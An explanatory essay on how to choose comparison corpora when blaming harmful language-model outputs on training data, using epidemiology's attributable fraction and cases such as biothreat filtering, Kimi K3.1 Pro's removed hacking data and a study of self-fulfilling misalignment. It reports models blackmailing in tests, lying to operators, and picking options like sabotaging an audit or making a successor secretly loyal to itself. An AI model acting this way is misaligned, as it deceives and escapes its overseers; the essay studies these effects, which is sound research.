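# Choosing the comparison when harmful AI outputs are blamed on training data

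## What it means to trace a harmful output to training data

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns by predicting text, and all the text it learns from is its training corpus. When a model produces something harmful, people often look for the cause in that corpus. They tend to claim that "the model does X because it was trained on D", where D is part of the corpus. For example, they might say that a model lies to its operators because it was trained on science fiction about treacherous robots, or that it can explain how to grow a virus because it was trained on virology papers. Anthropic gave this kind of explanation for why its model Claude resorted to blackmail in tests.

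A claim that training data D led a model to produce harmful output X compares the actual model, trained on the whole corpus, with the model that the same developer would have got from the corpus without D. The claim is that this second model would produce X less often, or never. In most cases nobody has trained the second model. For image generators, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, define the influence of a group of training pictures, such as one artistic style, as the difference between a model trained with the group and a model trained without it. Measuring that directly for ten styles would mean training eleven models, which soon becomes prohibitively expensive with large models.

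Sometimes the comparison lacks a model trained with the data in question. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model of DNA sequences, left viral genomes out of its training data. Researchers have since shown that further training on those genomes can improve some of the model's capabilities that could be misused. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering. The effect of the filter therefore remains a guess.

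Training data attribution is the field that tries to estimate such differences. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the question as how a model's output would change if someone removed a training example or gave it a different weight. The exact answer requires retraining, so most methods approximate the retrained model using less computation. These methods still involve a comparison with that model, even when it isn't stated.

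### The stages of training

"Trained on D" can refer to pretraining or post-training. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model contains a broad range of information and can continue almost any text. Post-training turns it into something people can use, typically an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), or reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't (reinforcement learning).

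Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any intermediate phase between them. The data is usually more specialised than in pretraining (code, mathematics, instructions) but still mixed with general text, and there is less of it.

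*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which tests how text about AI affects the models that learn from it, gives a sense of how much data each stage of training uses. Its models were pretrained on 500 billion tokens, or word pieces, and midtrained on 50 billion. Post-training used 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer.

A claim about virology papers is normally about pretraining data. If someone says instead that a model flatters its users because human raters rewarded flattery, the claim is about post-training data, and the model needed for comparison is one with the same pretraining but different rewards. Timing within a stage can also matter. In experiments with code, Liu and colleagues found that the best proportion of specialised data depended strongly on when they introduced it. A high proportion worked well early on, but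 the model needed a lower one later.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The two invented examples at the start, the lying and the virus, differ in kind. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a single model, similarly distinguishes the tasks a model can complete from the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists both capabilities and propensities as sources of systemic risk, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. The capabilities include offensive hacking, and the propensities include discriminatory bias.

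*PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily models turn to dangerous capabilities, compared its scores with a common ranking of general ability and found the two largely unrelated. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the top on ability and had one of the highest propensities for unsafe behaviour. Claude 4 Sonnet also ranked highly, but had a much lower propensity than most of the models above it.

Blaming D for a capability means claiming that without D the model would lack some knowledge or skill. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested such a claim directly by training models from scratch on an unfiltered corpus and on several versions without documents related to biological threats. The test for success was whether the filtered models knew much less about biological threats but about as much about everything else. A company can act on the same reasoning without publishing that kind of comparison. The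 Chinese developer Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and says this reduced the model's hacking skills (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

Claims about propensities need a different test, in which the model could act well or badly and the experimenter counts how often it acts badly. Tice and colleagues gave their models short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful, and recorded which one the model picked. They say that this measures propensity and not execution. A small model can pick "sabotage the audit" from a list without knowing how to do it. Evidence about one kind of claim shouldn't be applied to the other without an argument. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) deals with dangerous capabilities. It treats filtering against misaligned behaviour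 as a separate research direction and offers only a hypothesis that its results extend there.

### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they ask how much of a disease is due to an exposure, meaning a factor such as smoking or asbestos. One of their standard answers is the attributable fraction. Let R1 be the observed rate of harm, and R0 the rate that would hold under the reference condition, with the exposure absent. Then

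attributable fraction = (R1 − R0) / R1

*Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions* (Gonçalves and Suzuki, 2026) describes this as a contrast between a factual term, R1, which can be measured, and a counterfactual term, R0, which has to be obtained another way.

In an invented example, a model lies to its operator in 120 of 1,000 scenarios, so R1 is 0.12. The developer trains a second model in the same way, but on a corpus in which other novels replace the robot stories. This model lies in 90 of the scenarios, so R0 is 0.09. The attributable fraction is (0.12 − 0.09) / 0.12, or 25%, which means a quarter of the observed rate would disappear under the reference corpus. The claim "it lies because of the science fiction" would be right about 30 of the 120 lies, though the calculation doesn't identify which 30. The calculation also counts only the net excess,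 which can be smaller than the share of lies in which the stories played some causal part (the etiologic fraction).

If removing D makes the behaviour more common, the attributable fraction is negative and can't usefully be read as a share. The fraction can also understate how much knowledge a filter removes, because many capability tests are multiple-choice and random guessing gets about 25% of four-option questions right. If a filter lowers the score from 60% to 25%, the attributable fraction is only 58%, even though all the relevant knowledge is gone.

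The best-known version of the measure is for a population in which some people are exposed and others are not. Morton Levin introduced it in 1953 to quantify the impact of smoking on lung cancer, as Benichou (2007), in *Biostatistics and epidemiology*, recounts. Write p for the proportion of the population that is exposed, and RR for the relative risk, which is the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed. The share of all cases attributable to the exposure is

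p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

If an unexposed person's risk is 1, an exposed person's risk is RR and the population average is 1 + p(RR − 1). Without the exposure, everyone's risk would be 1, so the average would fall by p(RR − 1). Dividing that reduction by the original average gives Levin's formula. Suppose smoking multiplies the risk of a disease by ten. The formula gives 82% if half the population smokes and 31% if one person in twenty does. The attributable fraction differs even though the effect on each smoker is the same, so a fraction calculated for one population can't simply be applied to another.

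### Where patients and training runs differ

A model produces every output from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and those weights come from the whole corpus. Every output is therefore exposed, so p is 1 and Levin's formula reduces to (RR − 1)/RR, which equals (R1 − R0)/R1. Epidemiologists call this the attributable fraction among the exposed. Benichou retells a theoretical example of the same situation in epidemiology, in which a group of former soldiers had all been exposed to radiation in a nuclear weapon test, so the group contained nobody to compare them with.

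Levin's p is the proportion of a population that received any exposure. The share of the corpus that D makes up can't be used as p, because it is a dose, the amount of exposure a model received. If the robot stories were 1% of the text, using that 1% as p would wrongly turn the 25% above into about 0.3%. A meaningful p is available again only when the population covers several models, for instance all the chatbot answers given in a country in a month, some from models trained on D and some not.

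A more serious difference is the unit exposed, which is a person in a study of smoking and a training run in a study of training data. A smoking study may include thousands of people, but a thousand test answers from one model are more like a thousand blood samples from one patient than like a thousand patients.

Training involves chance. Developers start from random weights and feed in the data in random batches, so two runs on the same corpus can yield different models, as *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) stresses. With only one run on each corpus, it is hard to tell how much of the difference between the models comes from the data and how much from chance.

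Repeating the training runs would help show whether a difference between two models comes from their data or from chance. But each of the main runs by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, which is more than two years on a single chip. They did not have the resources to repeat the runs with different random starts. Their error bars come from asking the questions in eight formats, so they measure the effect of wording, not how much results would vary between runs on the same corpus. Tice and colleagues do cite other work in which training was surprisingly stable from one random start to the next, so a large gap between two of their models is probably not due to chance, but a gap of a few points could be.

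AI researchers have much more control over exposure than epidemiologists, who can rarely decide who smokes. Smokers also differ from non-smokers in other ways. Benichou describes a study of oral cancer in which smoking appeared to account for 51.3% of cases, but only 30.6% after adjusting for other factors. Levin's formula gives the right answer only if the unexposed have the risk that the exposed would have had without the exposure. Gonçalves and Suzuki show how to state this condition precisely, but observational data can't guarantee it. An AI researcher with enough computing power can come close to guaranteeing it by training two models with the same design, training procedure and corpus, except that D is left out of the second model's corpus. Apart from chance differences, the second model shows what the first would have been like without D.

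Even so, assigning the corpus does not perfectly isolate the content being removed. According to Benichou, an attributable fraction equals the share of disease that prevention would eliminate only if eliminating the exposure leaves the other risk factors unchanged. That condition is hard to meet with documents, which rarely contain only one thing. Removing the stories about treacherous robots also removes some of the corpus's dialogue, suspense and engineering jargon.

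### What a complete claim states

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that the influence of a training example has no definite value until someone specifies the behaviour, the change to the data, and the training process that turns the changed data into a changed model. They tested this on a simple classifier of clothing pictures, small enough that they could compute influence exactly. Changing just one of the three choices could reorder the list of most influential examples, and estimation error couldn't be the reason.

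When blaming a language model's output on its training data, it helps to further distinguish the data removed from the data that replaces it, and the prompts from the behaviour.

| The claim must state | In the invented example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and test | Lying to the operator, scored over 1,000 written scenarios |
| Exposure | All stories about treacherous robots in the pretraining data |
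| Reference corpus | The same corpus with other novels, of equal length, in their place |
| Later training | The same midtraining and post-training for both models |
| Prompts | The same scenarios and the same standing instructions for both models |

A model's choice may shift with the order in which the options appear, which is one reason Tice and colleagues varied the prompt format. Post-training has a larger effect than prompt format. In their experiment, it reduced but did not remove the differences that pretraining had produced, so a fraction measured on base models may not hold for the assistants people use.

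The reference corpus is the easiest item to leave out, because "without the robot stories" seems to describe one corpus but fits several. The developer could remove the stories and train on less text, replace them with more of what remains, or replace them with stories about robots that tell the truth. Each of these corpora would produce its own R0.

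## What the training data is compared with

Epidemiologists also have to choose a reference whenever they say what "unexposed" means.

### Reference exposures in epidemiology

The simplest reference is zero exposure. It suits smoking, because many people never smoke and researchers can observe how often they fall ill. Even so, "no smoking" has two meanings. Popova, Patra and Rehm (2009), in *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, estimated how much time Canadians spend in hospital because of tobacco. In the figures they used, a man who smokes has 13 times the lung cancer risk of a man who never smoked, and a former smoker has 6.75 times that risk. Compared with never having smoked, the attributable fraction among current smokers is (13 − 1)/13, or 92%. Compared with having stopped, it is (13 − 6.75)/13, or 48%. (The second figure is rough, since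 people who manage to stop may have smoked less to begin with.)

Training without D can likewise mean two things. A developer can train a model from scratch without D, or take a model that has already learned from D and leave D out of all later training. Like a former smoker, the second model may still be affected by its earlier exposure.

Some exposures, such as blood pressure and temperature, are never absent. To study deaths due to temperature, Gasparrini and Leone (2014), in *Attributable risk from distributed lag models*, used the temperature with the lowest mortality as their reference, which was 20°C in London and 21°C in Rome. Against that reference, temperature accounted for 13.59% of deaths in London between 1993 and 2006, nearly all of them due to cold. About 94% of London's days were colder than 20°C, so almost every day counted as exposed. A reference of 15°C would have given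 a smaller figure for the same deaths.

Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez distinguished four reference levels in *On the Comparable Quantification of Health Risks* (1999). Each has a counterpart for the previous section's invented model, which lies to its operator partly because of stories about treacherous robots.

| Reference | In epidemiology | For the robot stories |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | The exposure with the lowest risk, whether or not anyone could reach it | The corpus that would make the model lie least |
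| Plausible minimum | The lowest-risk exposure one can realistically imagine | The best corpus a developer could conceivably assemble |
| Feasible minimum | The lowest-risk exposure that some population has reached | The best corpus on which some developer has trained a comparable model |
| Cost-effective minimum | The exposure that would result from measures worth their cost | The corpus that remains after a filter cheap enough to be worth running |

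When the exposure is text, the reference corpus for the theoretical minimum has to produce a model about as capable as the real one. Otherwise the minimum would be no text at all, because an untrained network never produces lies. Calculation can't settle which of the four standards a developer should meet, because that is a question of norms.

The choice between these references can matter more than any detail of the measurement. In *The Expanding Burden of Elevated Blood Pressure in China*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2015) studied Jiangxi, a province of about 45 million people. Compared with the theoretical minimum, an average systolic pressure of 115 mm Hg, high blood pressure accounted for 22.0% of all deaths in 2010. Reaching that minimum would have added 3.04 years to life expectancy. They also calculated that lowering the average in every age group by 5 mm Hg would have added 0.41 years,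 and lowering it by 10 mm Hg would have added 0.85 years. These reductions are closer to what a health programme might achieve.

The gap was larger still for tobacco in Canada. Compared with no smoking, tobacco accounted for about 1.4 million days of acute hospital care in 2002. Popova and colleagues modelled a 10% price rise, counselling, nicotine replacement and advice from doctors, introduced together. These measures would have avoided 33,307 of those days, or 2.4%.

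To make such comparisons, they used a generalisation of the attributable fraction, the potential impact fraction. It compares the actual distribution of exposure with any alternative distribution, which need not be zero. Write P(x) for the share of people at exposure level x, P′(x) for the share at that level in the alternative, and RR(x) for the relative risk at that level. Then

potential impact fraction = (Σ RR(x)P(x) − Σ RR(x)P′(x)) / Σ RR(x)P(x)

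Each sum is an average risk relative to an unexposed person's. In an invented population, half the people don't smoke (relative risk 1), 30% smoke lightly (3) and 20% smoke heavily (10), so the average is 0.5 + 0.9 + 2.0 = 3.4. If everyone stopped and had the risk of a non-smoker, the average would be 1 and the fraction would be (3.4 − 1)/3.4, or 71%. If the heavy smokers only cut down to light smoking, the average would be 2.0 and the fraction would be 41%. With only two levels of exposure and an alternative in which nobody smokes, the formula reduces to Levin's.

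For a model, x would be the amount of D in its corpus. The formula then covers claims such as "halving the robot stories would have prevented a fifth of the lies", which are often more realistic than claims about removing every story. Such claims require measuring the rate at several values of x, because half the stories may not have half the effect.

### When the minimum is unknown

Researchers who don't know the minimum-risk exposure have to estimate it, usually by finding the level with the lowest estimated risk. If that level is at the edge of the data, where there are few people, the estimate can change a lot from one sample to the next. A broad low-exposure group is a more stable reference, but some of its members have more than the minimum risk, so the group's average risk is above the true minimum and the attributable fraction is too small.

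Choosing the best of many reference corpora causes the opposite error, making the attributable fraction too high. Suppose the developer in the invented example trains ten models on ten different reference corpora, and each model's true lying rate is 9%. With 1,000 scenarios per model, the measured rates will scatter around 9% with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, and the lowest of the ten will typically be near 7.6%. Using that rate as R0 gives an attributable fraction of 37% instead of the correct 25%.

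Testing the winning model again on fresh scenarios would remove this bias. If the models also differ because of chance in training, the developer would have to train the winner again too. It is safer to choose the reference corpus based on the claim, before seeing any results.

### The argument over "no obesity"

Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman (2008), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, made a more basic objection to some reference conditions. Many studies had estimated how many deaths obesity causes by comparing death rates at different levels of body mass index. But nobody can assign a body mass index directly. People can get from 32 to 24 by exercising, eating less, having surgery, taking up smoking or falling seriously ill, and these affect the risk of death differently even when the final index is the same. The death rate "if nobody were obese" therefore has no single value until someone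 specifies how people would lose the weight.

The studies fail a condition called consistency, which requires that a person observed at a given exposure level has the outcome they would have had if assigned that level. Researchers need this condition to link observed outcomes to counterfactual ones. If different ways of reaching the level lead to different outcomes, the counterfactual is ambiguous. Hernán and Taubman argued that this ambiguity also undermines the rest of the analysis. For example, researchers can't tell whether they have adjusted for the right differences between people if they don't know which intervention they are trying to imitate.

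One reply gives the estimate a more exact meaning. In *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, VanderWeele and Hernán (2013) showed that, given enough adjustment, such an estimate describes the result of a lottery that randomly assigns each person one of the routes, in the proportions in which similar people already take them. This quantity is well defined, though few would propose such a lottery as a policy.

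Others rejected the demand for a specified intervention. Jan Vandenbroucke, Alex Broadbent and Neil Pearce (2016) argued in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* that it makes the field too narrow by ruling out legitimate questions about causes. Judea Pearl (2018), in a reply that borrows the title *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, held that obesity has consequences of its own, however people gain or lose weight. He argued that researchers can analyse the side effects of diets and operations separately. Hernán later took a fairly relaxed position in *Does Water Kill?* (2016). He held that no intervention is ever completely specified, and that researchers only need to keep adding detail until experts see no remaining vagueness that would matter.

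"Without the robot stories" is ambiguous in the same way as "without obesity". The lottery doesn't help much here, because no population of story-free corpora exists from which to take the proportions. Pearl's reply is also harder to apply, because removing the stories means either training on less text or replacing them with other text. Even in theory, the developer can't set the amount of robot fiction to zero and leave everything else unchanged.

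Hernán's later standard works well for training data, and AI researchers, unlike epidemiologists, can carry out the intervention exactly as written. They can also check whether the remaining vagueness matters. If two kinds of replacement text give nearly the same R0, the claim doesn't need to specify which kind.

### Kinds of reference corpus

Six kinds of comparison cover most of what a developer might do about D. They differ in how much text the model is trained on, what that text is about, and how often the same document is repeated.

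| Reference corpus | Number of tokens | Topic mix | Repetition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D deleted, nothing added | Falls | Shifts away from D's subject | Unchanged | What if the developer had never collected D? |
| D deleted, other text repeated | Fixed | Shifts away from D's subject | Rises | What if the developer had done the same amount of training without D? |
| D replaced by harmless text on the same subject | Fixed | Nearly fixed | Unchanged | Is the harmful content responsible, or would any text on the subject do? |
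| D rewritten | Nearly fixed | Fixed | Unchanged | Which feature of the documents is responsible? |
| D kept, counter-examples added | Rises, unless other text makes way | Shifts towards D's subject | Unchanged | Can other text offset D? |
| The corpus of an earlier model | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed | How does the new model differ from the old one? |

Plain deletion is closest to what people usually mean by "if they hadn't trained on D". It works well when D is small. Taking 1% out of 500 billion tokens leaves 495 billion, and a loss that small should hardly matter. When D is a large part of the corpus, the new model may be worse at everything. Its score on a test of dangerous knowledge will then fall partly because it was trained on less text, regardless of what the deleted documents contained.

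Replacing D with repeats of other text keeps the amount of training the same but gives every remaining document more weight. If D was 8% of the tokens, the change is small, because the model is trained on the rest about 1.09 times on average. If D was half, the model is trained on everything else twice, and models memorise repeated text more readily. A developer with spare data could replace D with new documents instead, which avoids repetition but adds text that the original model was never trained on.

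Neither kind of deletion separates the harmful content from its subject. If a model trained without robot stories lies less, the cause may be the treachery in the stories or just the presence of AI characters with their own goals. Replacing the stories with harmless ones about robots would distinguish these explanations, but only if the replacements are neutral, since stories about conspicuously honest robots might teach honesty. If replacing the robot stories with other novels lowers the rate of lying from 12% to 9%, and replacing them with stories about honest robots lowers it to 6%, the attributable fraction rises from 25% to 50%, but part of that increase would be due to text that was never in the original corpus.

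Rewriting the stories allows a narrower comparison. An editor, or more likely another language model, could keep each story's plot, setting and length and change only the robot's deception. The rewritten stories would also differ from the originals in several unintended ways, because the rewriting model has its own style. A sensible control is to have the same model rewrite the stories with the deception left in, and to use those versions in the comparison corpus.

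Adding counter-examples can show whether they help prevent a behaviour, but it gives little evidence about what caused the behaviour. Similarly, aspirin can cure a headache without showing that a lack of aspirin caused it. Tice and colleagues tried both filtering and adding text in their experiment on text about AI, and the two sets of results need separate interpretations.

An earlier model is the easiest reference to obtain because it already exists, but it is the worst for isolating D. Developers tend to change the corpus, the amount of training, the rewards and sometimes the model's design between versions, so a difference in scores reflects all of these changes.

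### Filtering biology in *Deep Ignorance*

*Deep Ignorance*, the experiment in filtering out text related to biological threats, is a useful case because it used two different reference corpora. It trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. It then tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions that subject experts wrote about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. A low score suggests that a model also lacks more dangerous knowledge, which the test doesn't measure directly.

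The filtering began with a list of keywords that a language model compiled from 24,453 specialist documents. The filter flagged any document containing at least two of these terms. A second stage could send the flagged documents to a classifier, a smaller model trained to distinguish threat-related biology from ordinary biology. For example, the keyword filter might flag a public health notice about pathogens, and the classifier might then clear it. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training, so the resulting corpus is a good candidate for a minimum comparison that requires little extra computation.

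The strong filter used only the keywords and discarded every document they flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in midtraining. To keep the total at 550 billion tokens, the researchers trained the model on the remaining text slightly more than once. Keeping the total fixed rules out less training as the reason for any loss of knowledge, but the filter also removes a lot of harmless biology text.

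The weak filter dealt with part of that problem. It treated the pretraining text as the strong filter did, but in midtraining it used the classifier and removed only 4.96% of documents, compared with the strong filter's 9.36%. This implies that the classifier approved nearly half of the documents that the keywords had caught. The researchers then replaced the removed documents with other suspect documents that the classifier had approved, to keep the amount of scientific text about the same. The reference corpus for midtraining therefore contained harmless text on a similar subject.

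The unfiltered model scored 50% on the public version of WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%. When the models had to complete the answer themselves instead of choosing from a list, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions, though the effect was less complete. Their scores on general tests, including school and university subjects other than biology, showed no apparent decline, so it is unlikely that they lacked the threat-related knowledge simply because they were weaker models.

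These results are strong evidence that the filtered documents supplied the knowledge, but weaker evidence about which of those documents did. Both filters removed ordinary biology from pretraining along with threat-related biology, and some of the missing answers may depend on the ordinary biology. Testing this would require a model with approved biology text put back throughout pretraining as well.

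*Deep Ignorance* also provides a close parallel to Hernán and Taubman's argument about weight loss. Its researchers applied Circuit Breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when the target subject comes up, to unfiltered models. These models scored about as low as the filtered ones on the proxy questions and somewhat lower on multiple-choice questions. But with further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, Circuit Breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models remained ignorant. The phrase "a model without biothreat knowledge" is as ambiguous as "a person who is not obese", because two models with similar scores can behave differently later, depending on how they got those scores.

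The filtered models could still use biothreat information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance from a search tool. An attributable fraction measured on questions alone therefore can't be assumed to hold for an assistant that searches the web. With search, the model trained without the documents might do nearly as well as the model trained with them, in which case R0 would be close to R1 and the fraction would be small. Search wouldn't change the pretraining data's effect on what the model knows, but it would reduce the data's effect on what a user can get from the model.

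### Removing data at random

One way to control for having less data is to match the number of tokens. Another is to train a model after deleting the same amount of text at random instead of D. Any difference between this model and the one trained without D is then due to what D contained or to chance.

This control is especially useful in fine-tuning, where datasets are often small. In an invented example, fine-tuning on a whole dataset raises a model's rate of misaligned answers by 10 percentage points, and fine-tuning on a random half raises it by 20. The random half has roughly the same proportion of good and bad examples as the whole, so a change in the mix can't easily explain the difference, which must come from the smaller amount of data or from chance.

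In a hypothetical case, a filter removes half the examples because they look harmful, and training on the rest raises a model's rate of harmful outputs by 15 points. Training on all the examples would have raised it by 10 points, and training on a random half by 20. The filter did worse than no filtering, so someone might conclude that the removed examples were beneficial, but it did better than random removal. The comparison with random removal is the right one for judging whether the filter found harmful examples. A developer deciding whether to use the filter needs the comparison with no filtering, because filtering reduces the amount of data as well as removing the content it targets.

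In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how to predict before fine-tuning whether a dataset will make a model misaligned. Training on examples with a narrow flaw, such as bad advice in one field, sometimes makes a model behave badly in many others. For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer, and recorded how often a model chose that answer.

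Chen and colleagues used their own method to flag examples in UltraChat, a real collection of conversations for post-training. Models trained without the flagged examples were usually less misaligned on the multiple-choice questions than models trained on everything, but they had little advantage in a separate test with open-ended conversations. A claim that the flagged examples caused misalignment would therefore rest mainly on the multiple-choice results, with little support from the open-ended test.

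Fine-tuning on almost anything can shift a model's answers a little, so the researchers' definition of a successful forecast includes a control. They also trained models on harmless questions and answers about subjects such as astronomy and music theory. They counted a dataset as causing misbehaviour only if the increase in misbehaviour was statistically significant and exceeded the drift typical of harmless fine-tuning. A model trained on the suspect dataset is thus compared with both a model that has had no fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on harmless material. Without the second comparison, a dataset could be blamed for an effect that any dataset would have had.

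They also mixed bad examples into two real post-training collections at 10%, 25% and 50%, alongside clean versions. Such experiments supply the several rates needed to calculate a potential impact fraction. They can show how much a developer would gain by cutting bad examples from 50% to 10%, which may be the most an imperfect filter can achieve.

### Two references for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, and the apparent effect depends heavily on which model is used for comparison. The company tested the model on internal tasks that involve exploiting real software flaws. According to Constantin, a version trained with the hacking data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

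With the released model as the reference, the fraction attributable to the removed data is (90.5 − 81)/90.5, or about 10%. Using the predecessor as the reference instead gives (90.5 − 33.3)/90.5, or about 63%, which is also calculated correctly but does not measure the effect of the removed data.

K3 differs from its successor, K3.1 Pro, in much more than hacking data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more computing power spent on post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports independent scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which show broad improvement. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3 scored 13% and K3.1 Pro 67%. On the firm's Cyber Index, the score rose from 41% to 64%, even though K3.1 Pro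 was the version with the hacking data removed.

The 63% can't be due to that data, because the released model didn't train on the removed material in its later stages and still beat K3 by 47.7 percentage points on Moonshot's test. The version without cuts beat K3 by 57.2 points, so the cuts reduced the gap by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Better general coding skills and more practice at long tasks probably explain much of the rest.

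The 10% is the joint effect of text and reinforcement-learning tasks. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises Moonshot's explanation that the hacking ability came from security-related text in the midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) likewise reports that the company removed data from both the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning environments. The statement "10% of the skill came from cyberattack text" would therefore wrongly attribute the tasks' effect to the text. Separating the two effects would take at least one more model, with only the text or only the tasks removed.

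The comparison also doesn't cover everything the model read about hacking. K3.1 Pro starts from K3, and the cuts that Maier describes came after pretraining, so both versions would have kept whatever K3 had learned about software flaws in pretraining. A model trained from scratch without any security text might have scored much lower than 81%. The general coding tasks that Moonshot kept may also teach some of the same skills. Maier notes that the announcement gives no details of training data or compute, so outsiders can't tell whether Moonshot replaced what it cut with other tasks or trained on less.

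The size of the effect also depends on which outcome is measured. The share of tasks solved fell by about a tenth, from 90.5% to 81%, while the share failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. A score of 90.5% leaves little room for improvement, and the hardest tasks may matter most for misuse. An attributable fraction based on the overall success rate gives those tasks no extra weight.

Moonshot defines its aim by another comparison, with the models that other people can already get. It says it wants to avoid releasing open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", AsiaOne reports. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. K3.1 Pro would have beaten it without the cuts, but a reduction of about 10% put the released version behind, even though it could still solve four out of five tasks.

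## One experiment with four training corpora

Unlike Moonshot, Tice and colleagues released their models, training text and test questions, and they varied little except the text about AI.

Tice and colleagues were testing a hypothesis called self-fulfilling misalignment, a term they take from the researcher Alex Turner. A base model learns to predict what different characters will do next. A lot of writing about AI, from novels to safety research, describes systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. A model that is told it is an AI may therefore predict that it will deceive people too, and because a language model acts by predicting, it may then do so. By the same logic, text about well-behaved AI should make a model behave better. They presented the work at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, as the first controlled study of the hypothesis.

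### Four corpora and two sets of questions

All four models have 6.9 billion parameters. The unfiltered model comes from *Deep Ignorance* but has a new midtraining stage. The filtered model's corpus lacks most text about AI. The other two corpora keep all the ordinary text and add synthetic documents, which make up about 1% of the tokens. These documents show AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations in one corpus and behaving well in the other.

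The test consists of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts about AI safety. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. Blog posts, essays and podcasts supplied the themes of 2,671 questions. The synthetic documents cover the same themes, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. They take the form of news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction. The other 1,503 questions are based on a textbook. Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for them, so these held-out questions show whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

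The base models, before any post-training, chose the misaligned option at these rates:

| Training corpus | Covered questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered of text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

With two options, choosing at random would give 50%. The unfiltered model's 45% therefore shows a weak preference for behaving well rather than an inclination to misbehave. The filtered model had a stronger preference for behaving well. The 51% is about what a model with no preference would score.

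Small models also tend to favour whichever option comes first, and the unfiltered model did this more than the others. Each question appeared in both orders, so this bias pulls a model's score towards 50%. It probably explains little of the gap between 31% and 45%. The unfiltered model would have had to pick the first option about 86% of the time to produce the whole gap, but for most prompts the base models picked it 40% to 60% of the time.

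### Two attributable fractions

With the filtered corpus as the reference, the attributable fraction is (45 − 31)/45, or 31%, on the covered questions and (40 − 22)/40, or 45%, on the held-out questions. These are the shares of misaligned choices that would have disappeared if the developer had removed nearly all text about AI and repeated other text in its place.

With the aligned documents in the reference corpus, the fraction is (45 − 9)/45, or 80%, and on the held-out questions it is 85%. The reference corpus still contains every hostile portrayal of AI that was in the original, so the 80% is not the share of misaligned choices due to what the model read about AI. It reflects the presence of bad examples and also the absence of good ones, which the original corpus never had on this scale.

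The documents on misaligned AI allow a more direct test of whether bad examples cause bad choices. If the model trained on them is the actual model and the unfiltered model is the reference, the fraction is (51 − 45)/51, or 12%, on the covered questions and zero on the held-out ones. These results weakly support the hypothesis.

Two further models provide stronger support. Both were trained on the documents about misaligned AI only late in training, and on only about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the model that scored 51%. The model trained on these documents only during midtraining chose the misaligned option on 67% of the covered questions and 60% of the held-out questions. The model trained on them in a short extra stage after midtraining chose it on 74% and 68%, respectively. Guessing can't produce rates so far above 50%, so these models had learned to prefer the misaligned option.

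### What the filter removed

The filter was a blocklist that removed any document containing a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language model". It also removed documents that combined a word for an intelligent entity, such as "AI" or "robot", with a word from several other lists. These included "kills" and "dangerous", but also "goals" and "consciousness".

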